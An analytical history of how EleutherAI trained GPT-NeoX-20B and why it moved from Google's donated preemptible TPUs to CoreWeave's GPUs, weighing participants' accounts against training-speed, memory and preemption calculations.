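# EleutherAI's move from Google's donated TPUs to CoreWeave's GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B

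## EleutherAI, donated TPUs and the path to a 20-billion-parameter model

EleutherAI is an AI research group that began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that continues text by predicting one word after another. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI did not let outsiders download them. EleutherAI's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 20 billion parameters. When it came out in February 2022, it was the largest English language model the public could download.

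Google lent EleutherAI its first machines, which ran on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own chips for machine learning. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the group used Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) lent by the cloud company CoreWeave. Neither company charged for the chips, so a difference in price cannot explain why EleutherAI switched. The group also switched gradually, and was still training models on Google's TPUs months after it had agreed to use CoreWeave's GPUs.

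### The volunteers and their case for open models

According to EleutherAI's *FAQ*, the project started on 3 July 2020, when Connor Leahy posted a link to a new paper on the chat service Discord and proposed to give OpenAI "a run for their money". Leo Gao took him up on it. EleutherAI now names Leahy, Gao and Sid Black as its founders. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other disciplines. Nobody received a salary, and anyone could join the server and call themselves a member. Phang and colleagues admit that, as a result, volunteers drifted away, or delivered their work late or not at all. The group became a non-profit institute only in early 2023, a year after it had released GPT-NeoX-20B.

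EleutherAI also argued for an open GPT-3 on safety grounds. Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, later told the US Senate that the founders expected models like GPT-3 to shape the future of AI, and thought that withholding them stifled research on their limitations and biases. Leahy made the argument more fully in 2021, in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. He argued that some safety research, especially the study of what happens inside a model, needs the parameters, and that some behaviour worth studying appears only in large models. Because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, he inferred that researchers could safely have a model of that size and learn from it before anyone built a dangerous one. He also thought that keeping it from them would achieve little, because more than 99 per cent of the damage was done when OpenAI's paper showed every well-funded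 group that scaling up worked.

Leahy said EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could know what it might do. Open models may also help people who only want to make AI more powerful. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, accept that this is a real risk but answer that the laboratories pushing hardest to do that already had better models of their own. Leahy also claimed that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, "just about anyone can". This argument seems weaker, because most people cannot persuade a company to lend them a supercomputer, and by the middle of 2021 the volunteers' largest finished model had 6 billion parameters, far short of GPT-3's 175 billion.

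### Why a large model needs many linked chips

Training consists of running text through a model, measuring how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over. To do this quickly a chip needs the parameters in its own memory. At the usual four bytes each, the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2, OpenAI's model before GPT-3, come to 6 gigabytes. That is already a good part of the 16 gigabytes on a V100, a common Nvidia GPU in 2020, as *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI’s GPT-2 (124M version)* (2020) points out. The parameters are also only part of the load. Adam, the most common method of adjusting them, keeps two running averages for each one, which triples the total:

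memory ≈ 3 × 4 bytes × number of parameters

This gives 18 gigabytes for GPT-2, 240 for a model with 20 billion parameters and 2,100 for one with 175 billion, not counting the intermediate results stored during each training step. The GPUs EleutherAI eventually used, Nvidia A100s, had 40 gigabytes of memory each. Using two-byte numbers lowers the totals, but not nearly enough to fit either of the two larger models on one chip.

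A large model has to be split across several chips, which must constantly exchange results. Text passes through GPT-NeoX-20B's 44 layers in order, and Black and colleagues divided these into four blocks of consecutive layers. They also split the arithmetic inside each layer between two GPUs, so one copy of the model filled one eight-GPU server. They ran twelve servers, 96 GPUs in all, with each server processing different text, and combined the twelve sets of adjustments to the model at every step. This layout keeps the heaviest traffic inside a server, because GPUs that share a layer must exchange numbers within every layer, while the servers can wait until the end of a step to exchange their adjustments.

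The need for fast links also rules out pooling volunteers' home computers. EleutherAI considered this but rejected it because it judged that training was too sensitive to work that way with existing methods, that it could not realistically attract enough contributors to exceed the computing power it already had, and that the available schemes offered no protection against a malicious participant. It therefore needed chips housed together in a data centre, and had to rely on the companies that owned them.

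Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes a TPU chip as one or more cores, each with units for multiplying matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. Google connects many of these chips through a fast network to form a "pod". Google Cloud's *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods* explains that a customer can use part of a pod, called a "slice", and program it as a single machine. The label "v3-256" means a slice of 256 third-generation cores. In 2020, outsiders could use TPUs only through Google's cloud, whereas many cloud companies rented out Nvidia's GPUs.

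Google also offers cheaper, "preemptible" TPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Preemptible TPUs*, Google may shut these machines down at any time if it needs the capacity elsewhere. The user can then continue a training run only from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. This means starting a new machine, loading the latest checkpoint and repeating any work done since it was saved. If no slice of the right size is free, training can't resume until one is. The GPUs could also fail, and Black and colleagues set their software to save a checkpoint every 500 steps of the 150,000-step run, or about every six hours at its average pace.

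### Google's programme of free TPUs

Stone (2017) announced in *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, published on 17 May, that Google would give researchers free use of 1,000 Cloud TPUs. The TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC) was named after TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning. Applicants did not have to be academics, and Google especially encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply. It granted access for a limited time, but people could apply again with new projects. In return, it expected them to publish their results openly, even if only in a blog post, and to give feedback on the programme and the chips.

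By June 2021, Google had renamed the programme the TPU Research Cloud (TRC). Shawn Presser, on whose Discord server EleutherAI's founders had first talked, mentioned the "new name" that month in *How do I get started with JAX on TPU VMs?* (2021). Participants still had to publish and give feedback, and they must also follow Google's principles for AI, according to its *TPU Research Cloud*. They get the TPUs free but pay for data storage and for the ordinary virtual machines that drive the chips, according to Google's *FAQ*.

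Users' accounts of the programme are warm. Presser wrote that Google granted access for 30 days at a time and almost always extended it on request. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)* recounts how a 17-year-old with no high-school diploma asked for a pod and had an offer the next day. These users were grateful and had received most of what they asked for, so their accounts may flatter the programme a little. The 17-year-old had hoped to train the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but Google offered him a preemptible 128-core slice for seven days, which was too short, so he trained a 124-million-parameter version instead. The slice reset every 24 hours, and he usually had to resume a 20-hour run at least once.

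Leahy had done better a year earlier, when he was an undergraduate in Munich with no funding. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the TFRC team, who usually gave him more. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) reports that he trained a copy of the full-sized GPT-2 on a preemptible v3-512 slice in about a week, "with interruptions". He worked on it for about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on other cloud services. He reckoned the slice was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

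The copy, however, was much worse than the original. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) reports scores on three standard tests, where lower is better. OpenAI's model scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He blamed differences in his training set-up and decided not to release the model. One difference was the optimizer. Leahy could not fit the model and the Adam optimizer in a v3 TPU's memory, even with two-byte numbers, so he switched to Adafactor, which needs less memory. The slice as a whole had plenty of memory, so presumably each core had to hold a complete copy of the model. A model a hundred times larger would need software that could divide it among the cores, whatever the size of the slice.

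### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs in the summer of 2020, and the group started with those. It used Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library, to divide its models among the TPU cores, and called the resulting project GPT-Neo. In October 2020 the group said it had limited access to preemptible TPUs. By then it had run models of up to 100 billion parameters, but the largest it had finished training had 1.3 billion, a little smaller than Leahy's GPT-2.

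| Date | Event | Chips and software |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Volunteers found EleutherAI on Discord | TPUs, through TFRC |
| 2 January 2021 | EleutherAI announces its agreement with CoreWeave | GPUs, still to come |
| 21 March 2021 | EleutherAI releases GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | TPUs, Mesh TensorFlow |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI releases GPT-J-6B | TPUs, JAX |
| About November 2021 to late January 2022 | EleutherAI trains GPT-NeoX-20B | GPUs, GPT-NeoX |
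| 9 February 2022 | The public can download GPT-NeoX-20B | |

The training dates for GPT-NeoX-20B are estimates. Black and colleagues report 1,830 hours of training, or about 76 days. EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) introduced the finished model a week before the public could download it, so training must have begun by mid-November 2021.

Work on the two kinds of chip overlapped for much of 2021. EleutherAI announced the agreement with CoreWeave before it had released any language model, and its programmers soon began writing GPT-NeoX, their software for training on GPUs. The next two models it released were both trained on TPUs. The overlap may have been short for GPT-Neo. According to the group's history, the training took place after EleutherAI finished collecting its data around New Year, but the finished models also sat in storage for "several months" before March. These two statements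 are hard to reconcile unless much of the training was over by early January.

While EleutherAI waited for CoreWeave's hardware, it used what it called its "spare TPUs" to train GPT-J-6B, a model more than twice the size of the largest GPT-Neo. Ben Wang wrote new software for it in JAX, a newer Google library for numerical computing. He was also among the early users of a new way to access TPUs. Customers had previously reached them only over a network, from a separate machine. On 1 June 2021, five months after EleutherAI had announced that it would build its GPT-3 on GPUs, Spiridonov (2021) announced in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier* that customers could now run programs directly on the computers that housed the TPUs.

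## What the participants said about the reasons

### Asking Google for more

Before CoreWeave came along, EleutherAI planned to ask Google for more TPUs. In its FAQ on 27 October 2020, under the question of how it would train such big models, EleutherAI wrote that it had "limited access to preemptible TPUs". It meant to ask "please, sir, may I have some more?" and, if that failed, to "consider other options". The plan was reasonable, since asking had worked for Leahy in 2019. On the same page, the group also invited anyone with access to large quantities of CPUs (ordinary processors), GPUs or TPUs to write to Sid Black, and claimed that its Mesh TensorFlow software could train models on GPUs as well as TPUs.

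EleutherAI's October 2020 appeal for hardware is probably its least biased statement on the subject, because it had no rival donor to please at the time, though it did have some reason to emphasise its shortage. EleutherAI mentioned both the amount of computing power and Google's ability to take the machines back, but did not say which was the bigger problem.

In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, complained in his newsletter that Google was helping others release models like GPT-3 through TFRC without having to say whether it approved of their release. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane, 2023) quotes an EleutherAI member's reply on Twitter. The member wrote that the head of TFRC knew exactly what the group was doing because they had discussed it with him several times, largely to get "enough non-preemptible TPU access to scale to 100B models", which "wasn't in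 the cards". The remark is more believable because the member was answering Clark and had no need to justify the switch to GPUs.

Toby Shevlane conducted 42 interviews between 2019 and 2021 for *The artefacts of intelligence*, his Oxford doctoral thesis about how AI researchers share their work. In one of them, Leahy told him there was "no way" Google could have given the group enough TPUs, for long enough, to train a GPT-3. Shevlane reports that by December 2020 the team was ready to give up on a model of that size.

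It isn't clear whether Google could not or would not provide the chips, since neither Leahy nor the member on Twitter gave Google's side. The request was certainly much larger than the ones Google had granted before. Leahy put the value of the computing power behind his GPT-2 copy at around $43,000. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $500,000 worth of free TPU time on their own copy in 2019, though Gokaslan said most of it was wasted. An OpenAI employee, under a pseudonym, told Shevlane that GPT-3 cost "in the millions-ish range". So EleutherAI probably needed several times what Google had given the Brown students, and many times what it had given Leahy.

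### CoreWeave's offer

EleutherAI had asked the public for processors of any kind, and CoreWeave approached it in December 2020. CoreWeave had a large number of GPUs because it had started out mining cryptocurrency, and it was moving into renting out computing power. EleutherAI therefore didn't compare the two kinds of chip and then look for a supplier of the better one. If Google had offered enough TPUs that autumn, the group would quite possibly have stayed with them.

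Biderman announced the agreement on Discord, in a message that EleutherAI later reprinted. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs needed for a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would say "thank you" very loudly, publish the model's parameters for anyone to use, and distil the model, which means training a smaller model that imitates it and costs less to run. Neither side would pay the other. Biderman added that the group had already planned to distil and publish the model, and that CoreWeave was keen on open-source code and on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". (OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.) She was inviting new members to help with the code, and she did not mention Google or give a reason for leaving TPUs.

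The most specific reason on record appeared later in January, in a VentureBeat article based on an interview with Leahy. According to the article, the team had concluded that training a GPT-3-like model would take at least two years, even with Google's generous supply of TPUs. The estimate is in the reporter's words, and the reporter did not explain how the team calculated it, how many TPUs it assumed or whether it allowed for interruptions. The speeds EleutherAI later published make a rough check possible.

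According to the article, the team reached this conclusion before CoreWeave approached it. But Leahy gave the interview later, after promising to thank CoreWeave loudly, and a story in which CoreWeave rescued the project was a good way to do that. He also had a reason not to exaggerate CoreWeave's role, because his group was still using Google's TPUs and would need them for months more.

Leahy described much the same terms to VentureBeat and added "and that's all". In a fuller account to Shevlane, he said that CoreWeave had no machine-learning engineers, so EleutherAI would test its hardware and work out what training such a model required, and CoreWeave would then buy the equipment. EleutherAI was doing skilled work that CoreWeave would otherwise have had to pay for. This is consistent with Biderman's statement that no money changed hands, but it makes the arrangement look more like a trade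 than a gift.

When Shevlane interviewed Leahy in April 2021, CoreWeave did not yet have the machines it was promising. It had ordered hundreds of GPUs, but a worldwide chip shortage was delaying them. In the meantime, EleutherAI had only its TPUs for large training runs.

### Complaints about the software

In July 2021, EleutherAI published a history of its first year, full of jokes and old chat messages, in which it gave another reason to be glad of the move. The group wrote that its agreement with CoreWeave had released it from "the torment of having to work with TPUs without JAX", and called TensorFlow's documentation a "kafkaesque nightmare". In one of the messages, Black says he hates Mesh TensorFlow after finding that two functions with the same name do different things. In another, Leahy jokes about debugging TensorFlow at two in the morning.

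EleutherAI wrote this for fun, half a year after the decision, and people who have changed tools tend to enjoy criticizing the old ones. The chat messages are better evidence because the members wrote them while doing the work. They show that the programmers were annoyed, but nobody in them proposes giving up TPUs.

Some of the trouble also had little to do with the chips. EleutherAI gives one exchange as a "representative example" of training GPT-Neo. In it, Leo Gao reports that the program keeps crashing, then finds that the crash goes away if the program loads a certain library earlier, and that it happens in only one of his Python installations. The same sort of fault could occur on a GPU. EleutherAI also had a year of "aggressively boring debugging" on CoreWeave's machines, as it put it when it announced GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022.

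The qualification "without JAX" matters because EleutherAI says in the same history that GPT-J, which it trained with JAX, needed much less wrangling than the GPT-Neo models. A better library could evidently solve much of the problem on TPUs. However, EleutherAI thought JAX was not yet usable enough at the start of 2021, and Ben Wang designed his JAX software for models of fewer than 20 billion parameters. A group that wanted to start building a model like GPT-3 that January therefore had no easy way to do so on TPUs.

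The programmers' choice of software is perhaps better evidence of their reasons than their jokes. In October 2020 they had claimed that their Mesh TensorFlow software ran on GPUs. If so, they could have used it at CoreWeave. Instead they based GPT-NeoX on Megatron, Nvidia's code for training large language models, and on DeepSpeed, a similar library from Microsoft. They may have done this mainly for speed, since Biderman's announcement mentioned that they were still working out how to "maximize efficiency". EleutherAI's *Training LLMs* now lists the Mesh TensorFlow software as retired and recommends GPT-NeoX.

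### What the two companies wanted

CoreWeave wanted an open model like GPT-3 that its customers could use and serve, according to VentureBeat. The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* (2021) reported that the company planned to host copies for paying customers. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, so a small cloud company could not host it and needed a substitute.

Giving the model away would not hurt this business. Leahy told Shevlane that running GPT-3 would take hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who downloaded an equivalent would have to rent a machine. Distilling the model would also help the business, because a smaller model is cheaper to host.

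CoreWeave (2022) advertised GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February, the day EleutherAI announced it. The company presented the model and GooseAI, a language-model service it ran with a firm called Anlatan, as products on its own cloud. EleutherAI delayed the public download by a week "as a thank you to our generous compute donors". Biderman had not listed a head start among the terms in January 2021, though a week was short compared with the several months of free GPUs.

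Google's motives are harder to establish, because the fullest account comes from a user of its programme. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers on work that could only be done on TPUs, because companies building on that work would then have to pay for TPUs. He thought GPT-2 had been "really good marketing". For a time, models of that kind were much easier to train on TPUs, because training them on GPUs meant writing a lot more code. Nvidia closed the gap when it published Megatron in August 2019. Shevlane adds that researchers tailor their training code to one type of chip, so anyone who builds on a project that used TPUs has a reason to use them too.

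Leahy's simpler theory was that somebody on Google's team found his project "all really funny" and wanted to see what would happen. But his own account fits Gokaslan's explanation better. He had more or less given up on copying GPT-2 when the TFRC team emailed to ask for feedback on the hardware. He sent detailed comments, and they asked whether he was working on any papers or blog posts. They offered him the extra machines only after he had described the project and said he would need far more TPUs.

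The feedback that Google requires of participants fits Gokaslan's account, and so does Google's *Researcher Spotlight*, which displays praise from users such as Ross Wightman, who created a large open library of image models. This doesn't prove that marketing was the main purpose. Gokaslan was guessing at the motives of people who had helped him, and he was talking about 2019, before EleutherAI existed.

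If he was right, Google's refusal of the larger request is a little surprising, because an open GPT-3 trained on TPUs would have been a better advertisement than any copy of GPT-2. Fear of bad publicity might explain it. According to Gokaslan, the TFRC team asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, since Leahy's had attracted too much attention and Google did not want headlines about handing out "dangerous compute". Clark's complaint in 2021 was the kind of criticism Google had hoped to avoid. But nobody in EleutherAI has said on record that Google refused for this reason, and the group still had Google's TPUs for GPT-J, which it released three months after Clark wrote. It seems more likely that Google simply did not have enough chips to spare for one very large free project.

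### How far the accounts agree

The limited, preemptible supply of TPUs is the only one of these reasons that EleutherAI had put in writing before it dealt with CoreWeave. The two-year estimate and the story that the team was about to give up came out afterwards, although both describe what the team believed beforehand. Relief at escaping Mesh TensorFlow was mentioned last. It is best understood as a benefit of the move that the programmers had good reason to welcome, and perhaps as a reason for accepting CoreWeave's offer quickly. There is no sign that it led them to look for another donor.

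The accounts agree that Google's supply was too small, but they are less independent than they look. VentureBeat, The Batch and Shevlane all relied on Leahy, and the FAQ and Twitter reply that partly support him also came from inside EleutherAI. Still, Leahy's account changed little from January to April 2021, and it matches what the group had written in October, before it had a deal to justify.

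Nobody named preemption as the decisive reason. The strongest evidence that it mattered is the Twitter reply, since the group had specifically asked for TPUs that Google would not take back. But the same request was for enough TPUs to reach 100 billion parameters, so the refusal does not show whether a larger preemptible supply would have satisfied the group. Leahy's remark that Google could not provide enough TPUs "for long enough" is also ambiguous, since he may have meant interruptions or only how many months Google would have had to reserve the machines.

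All of these complaints about the TPU supply concern a model of 100 billion parameters or more. No one making them claimed that Google's TPUs were too few for a 20-billion-parameter model, the size EleutherAI eventually trained on CoreWeave's GPUs.

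## What the speed figures show about the TPUs' limits

EleutherAI estimated that training a GPT-3 on Google's TPUs would take at least two years, but it never published the calculation. It did publish how fast its own models trained, and from those speeds we can roughly calculate how long the same machines would have needed for larger models. All the training times below are calculated from published data unless they are attributed to whoever reported them. The calculations assume uninterrupted runs, except at the end, where preemption is taken into account.

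They rest on one rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and compute is measured in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Predicting a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, because the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. These estimates leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is a fairly small part of the total in models of this size.

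### How much of the trouble was software

When Aran Komatsuzaki, who had proposed GPT-J-6B, announced the model in June 2021, he compared its speed with that of GPT-Neo 2.7B. On a v3-256 slice, GPT-J processed 151,000 tokens a second, and GPT-Neo, with less than half as many parameters, processed 148,000. By the rule above, GPT-J's software did about 5.4 petaFLOP of useful work per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), which matches Komatsuzaki's figure, and GPT-Neo's did about 2.4. He puts the slice's theoretical maximum at 13.4, so GPT-J reached about 40 per cent of it and GPT-Neo about 18 per cent.

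The resulting model was also good, unlike Leahy's copy of GPT-2. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GPT-J 6B*, lists its accuracy on four standard tests beside that of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The two models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other on every test.

Some of the extra speed came from changes Wang and Komatsuzaki made to the model's design, not from JAX. They doubled the width of its attention heads, the parts that compare tokens, which Komatsuzaki says made training noticeably faster. They also ran the two halves of each layer in parallel, so the cores had to exchange results less often. Black and colleagues report that this second change raised the speed of the JAX code by 15 per cent. Without it, GPT-J would still have been almost twice as efficient as GPT-Neo.

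The larger benefit for programmers may have been that they could see what their code was doing. JAX code looks much like ordinary numerical Python. In *How do I get started with JAX on TPU VMs?*, Presser describes pausing a training program halfway through a calculation and printing any value he liked. He writes that TPUs had been "a complete pain in the ass to use" with TensorFlow, and that he had been prepared to spend a year making TensorFlow behave like a different library. Presser is an enthusiast whose guide includes fan fiction about JAX, but he had used TPUs for nearly two years and had plenty to compare it with.

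Direct access to the TPUs' host machines removed another obstacle. Spiridonov explains that a large slice could previously need a fleet of separate virtual machines just to supply it with data. With direct access, the hosts could process the data, and programs no longer had to make round trips across the data centre's network. Gridspace, a company that analyses phone calls, said its training runs immediately became twice as fast on TPUs of the same size. Google chose that testimonial for its announcement, so the usual gain was probably smaller.

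Google had let selected customers try direct access since October 2020, the month EleutherAI appealed for hardware. Part of the remedy therefore already existed when the group was looking for another donor, but most users could not get it. By June 2021 anyone could, and Wang had published working JAX code, so the software problem was much smaller than it had been eight months earlier.

However, it was smaller only for models of moderate size. The early documentation on GitHub for Wang's code, *Mesh Transformer JAX*, gives a limit of about 20 billion parameters on third-generation TPUs and refers people with larger models to GPT-NeoX or DeepSpeed. The code divided each layer among several cores, which had to exchange results within the layer, and Wang thought larger models needed a different method. A later version of the documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax*, raises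 the limit to about 40 billion. That is less than a quarter of GPT-3's size, so EleutherAI would have had to write more software for a model as large as GPT-3 on either chip. The JAX code also depended heavily on Wang, and by June 2023 it was "mostly unmaintained", according to Stanford CRFM's *Levanter* (2023).

### How large a slice GPT-3 needed

OpenAI used about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, roughly 21 times as much as GPT-J took. One v3-256 slice would have needed about 670 days to do that much computation at GPT-J's efficiency, and about four years at GPT-Neo's. The 670-day estimate is optimistic because it depends on someone having written JAX code that could train a model 29 times the size of GPT-J as efficiently.

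The reported estimate of at least two years is much closer to the lower figure, but the team made it before GPT-J existed, so GPT-Neo's speed is a better guide to what the team could have expected. At that speed, a v3-512 slice would have needed about 760 days, or roughly two years. Leahy had borrowed a slice of that size in 2019, so the team may have assumed that Google would lend it one again and leave it running.

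This could easily be a coincidence. EleutherAI's total TPU allotment is unknown. Komatsuzaki thanks Google for "TPU pods, including TPU v3-256", which suggests that the group had other slices, though it may not have been able to use them together on one model. The team may also have expected faster software and then added time for interruptions and failed attempts. Still, two years is believable, and there is no reason to think Leahy inflated the figure to make CoreWeave look good.

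Google's chips could have trained a GPT-3 in a reasonable time if EleutherAI had had enough of them. Presser recalls that in December 2020, the month CoreWeave approached EleutherAI, Google's TPU team demonstrated JAX training a very large model on 4,096 cores. At GPT-J's efficiency, a slice of that size would have trained GPT-3 in about six weeks, assuming speed rose in proportion to the number of cores. Even a v3-256 had enough memory on paper. At 16 gigabytes per core, it had about 4,100 gigabytes, and GPT-3's parameters and Adam's running averages need about 2,100.

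The speed figures support Leahy's explanation that Google could not provide enough TPUs for long enough, and make it less likely that the TPU itself was unsuited to the job.

### The 20-billion-parameter model on TPUs and GPUs

InfiniBand, a fast network often used in supercomputers, connected the twelve servers in CoreWeave's cluster, and the GPUs could send data over it directly. Black and colleagues report 117 teraFLOP per second for each GPU (a teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), or 11.2 petaFLOP per second for all 96, more than twice GPT-J's 5.4. But the comparison is unfair to the TPUs, because the GPU figure appears to include work that the GPUs did twice.

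To adjust a model's parameters, a chip needs the intermediate results it produced while making predictions. These take up a lot of memory, so programmers often have the chip discard most of them and recalculate them later. The extra pass through the model raises the work from about six FLOP per parameter per token to about eight, but only the lower count measures progress in training. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) calls the lower count "model FLOPs" and the higher one "hardware FLOPs".

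Recomputation can still be worthwhile. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Nvidia, 2021) reports that recomputation slowed the training of a 145-billion-parameter model by up to a third when each step covered little text. But it also freed enough memory for larger steps, which let the model train up to twice as fast as it ever did without recomputation.

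Black and colleagues had recomputation switched on. A calculator that one of the model's co-authors posted on GitHub counts the extra pass whenever that setting is on, so the group may well have counted the 117 teraFLOP in the same way. The length of the run points to the same conclusion. The model went through 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, or 473 billion tokens in all, which required about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP of useful work. If all of the 117 teraFLOP had been useful, the GPUs would have finished in 58 days. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the Megatron team's formula for a run with recomputation:

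training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters / (number of GPUs × speed of each GPU)

This predicts 78 days, close to the 76 that the run actually took.

Dividing the useful work by those 76 days gives about 8.6 petaFLOP per second for the whole cluster, 1.6 times the speed of the v3-256 slice. The table applies the three speeds to three models. Every figure except the 76 days is a calculation that assumes the same efficiency at every size.

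| Model | v3-256 slice, GPT-Neo's efficiency | v3-256 slice, GPT-J's efficiency | CoreWeave's 96 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful petaFLOP per second | 2.4 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | 70 days | 31 days | 20 days |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 270 days | 120 days | 76 days (actual) |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 1,510 days | 670 days | 420 days |

EleutherAI could therefore have trained a 20-billion-parameter model on the slice it used for GPT-J, if Google had let it keep the slice for about four months. On a v3-512, training would have taken about two months, slightly less than it took on the GPUs. The model would have been at the limit Wang first gave for his code, which was 20 billion parameters. The group would also have needed time for trial runs. Black and colleagues spent the equivalent of another 920 hours of the cluster's time on scaling, testing and evaluation, about half as long as the training itself.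 The same proportion on the v3-256 slice would have brought the total to about six months.

Nvidia rates the A100 at up to 312 teraFLOP per second, so the GPU cluster's useful speed was about 29 per cent of its maximum, compared with GPT-J's 40 per cent on the TPUs. Better software therefore does not explain the GPUs' advantage. The GPUs' percentage was lower partly because a 20-billion-parameter model has to be spread over more chips than a 6-billion-parameter one, or at least over more of their memory, and the chips lose time exchanging results. GPT-NeoX later improved, and *transformer math*, EleutherAI's guide to the arithmetic of training, gives its speed as 150 teraFLOP per second on each A100.

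The cluster was also too small for the model CoreWeave had agreed to support. Training GPT-3 on it would have taken about 14 months, which is better than two years but still a long time for volunteers to keep one run going. Meta's LLaMA team reported in 2023 that it had trained a 65-billion-parameter model in about 21 days on 2,048 A100s. By the same rule of thumb, that run took 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. On 96 GPUs, it would have taken about 15 months even at Meta's speed per GPU, and about two years at the speed of CoreWeave's cluster.

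### What preemption could cost

All these times assume that the machine keeps running, which preemptible TPUs did not. TechTarget's *Google preemptible VMs reduce cloud costs with a catch* explains that Google shuts down every preemptible virtual machine within 24 hours, with 30 seconds' warning. Preemptible TPUs would behave similarly, according to Saeta (2018), in *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*. Google Cloud's *Manage TPU Spot VMs* describes another kind of interruptible TPU, introduced since then, that has no 24-hour limit.

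A simple formula gives the approximate share of running time that a training run loses:

lost share ≈ d/t + (t/2 + R)/M

Here d is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, R the time needed to restart, and M the average running time between interruptions. The first term is the time lost to saving, and the second is the time lost to interruptions, each of which destroys half an interval's work on average and requires a restart. Saving more often makes the first term larger and the second smaller, and the total is lowest when t = √(2dM).

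EleutherAI did not publish these values for its slices, so this example assumes that saving a checkpoint takes 2 minutes, restarting takes 20, and Google takes the slice back every 24 hours. The best interval between checkpoints is then about 76 minutes, and the run loses about 7 per cent of its time. A 120-day run would take about 129 days. If the group saved only every six hours, as it later did on CoreWeave's GPUs, the loss would be about 15 per cent. If Google took the slice back every six hours and the group shortened the checkpoint interval to the best value for that case, the loss would be about 16 per cent.

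Losses of this size would hardly stop a project, but waiting for a new slice could be much worse. If the group had to wait six hours after each daily interruption, the waits would add another 25 per cent to the running time, and the 120-day run would take about 161 days. Better checkpointing would not reduce this delay, because the program would have no machine to run on.

The wait is probably longer for larger slices, since Google has to find more linked cores that nobody else is using. A model like GPT-3 would have needed a very large slice for a long time, so availability could well have mattered more than the interruptions. That would explain why EleutherAI asked for TPUs that Google would not take back. Wang was looking for another way around the problem. In Google's announcement of direct access, he mentions splitting a model across several preemptible slices, which might have let the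 group use smaller slices as they became free.

Preemptible TPUs could save paying customers money, because the 70 per cent discount Saeta announced would more than cover the extra cost of a run that took a third longer. EleutherAI already had its TPUs free, so preemption delayed its runs without saving it money.

GPT-J's training time gives a rough check on how much time the group lost. Hugging Face gives its training data as 402 billion tokens, which should have taken about 31 days at 151,000 tokens a second. Komatsuzaki reports that training took "roughly five weeks". If that means four and a half to five and a half weeks, the run lost between 2 and 20 per cent of its time, including any pauses for saving and testing the model. In the hypothetical case with six-hour waits, a quarter of the time is lost, so GPT-J's training probably did not have daily interruptions followed by waits that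 long. But it isn't clear whether its slice was preemptible. Wang's code could handle preemptible TPUs, according to its documentation, but Google may have lent him a slice that it did not take back.

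## What the GPU project delivered and what it shows about dependence on donors

EleutherAI announced its agreement with CoreWeave in January 2021 but didn't start its large training run until about ten months later. In March, Sid Black wrote that the new GPU code was mostly stable and that the team was "just waiting on the hardware to scale up". By July the code could handle a model of 175 billion parameters, according to EleutherAI, but the group had no machine to train one on because a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying CoreWeave's cluster.

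Training the model on Google's TPUs would have taken less time than waiting for the GPUs. EleutherAI released GPT-J in early June 2021. If it had then trained a 20-billion-parameter model on the same v3-256 slice, the training would have ended in about October, or December with trial runs included. EleutherAI did not finish GPT-NeoX-20B until late January 2022. This comparison relies on hindsight, because in June the group still hoped to build something the size of GPT-3 and thought the GPUs might arrive soon. Google might also have wanted its slice back.

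### Faults in the run

CoreWeave finished the cluster in the second half of 2021. In a second history of the group, EleutherAI calls the first results "subpar to say the least". The volunteers had never worked with a network like InfiniBand, and they spent two weeks changing settings and timing small operations before they were satisfied.

The team also overlooked storage. Most groups delete old checkpoints during a training run, but EleutherAI wanted to keep them all so that researchers could study how the model changed as it learned. It later offered researchers 150 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps. At about 240 gigabytes each, including Adam's running averages, these would fill roughly 36 terabytes. The disk was too small to hold them all, so the team decided to let the run continue and move old checkpoints to slower storage by hand. More than once nobody remembered to do this, and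 the run crashed. If it crashed because it could not save a checkpoint, it presumably also lost the work done since the previous one.

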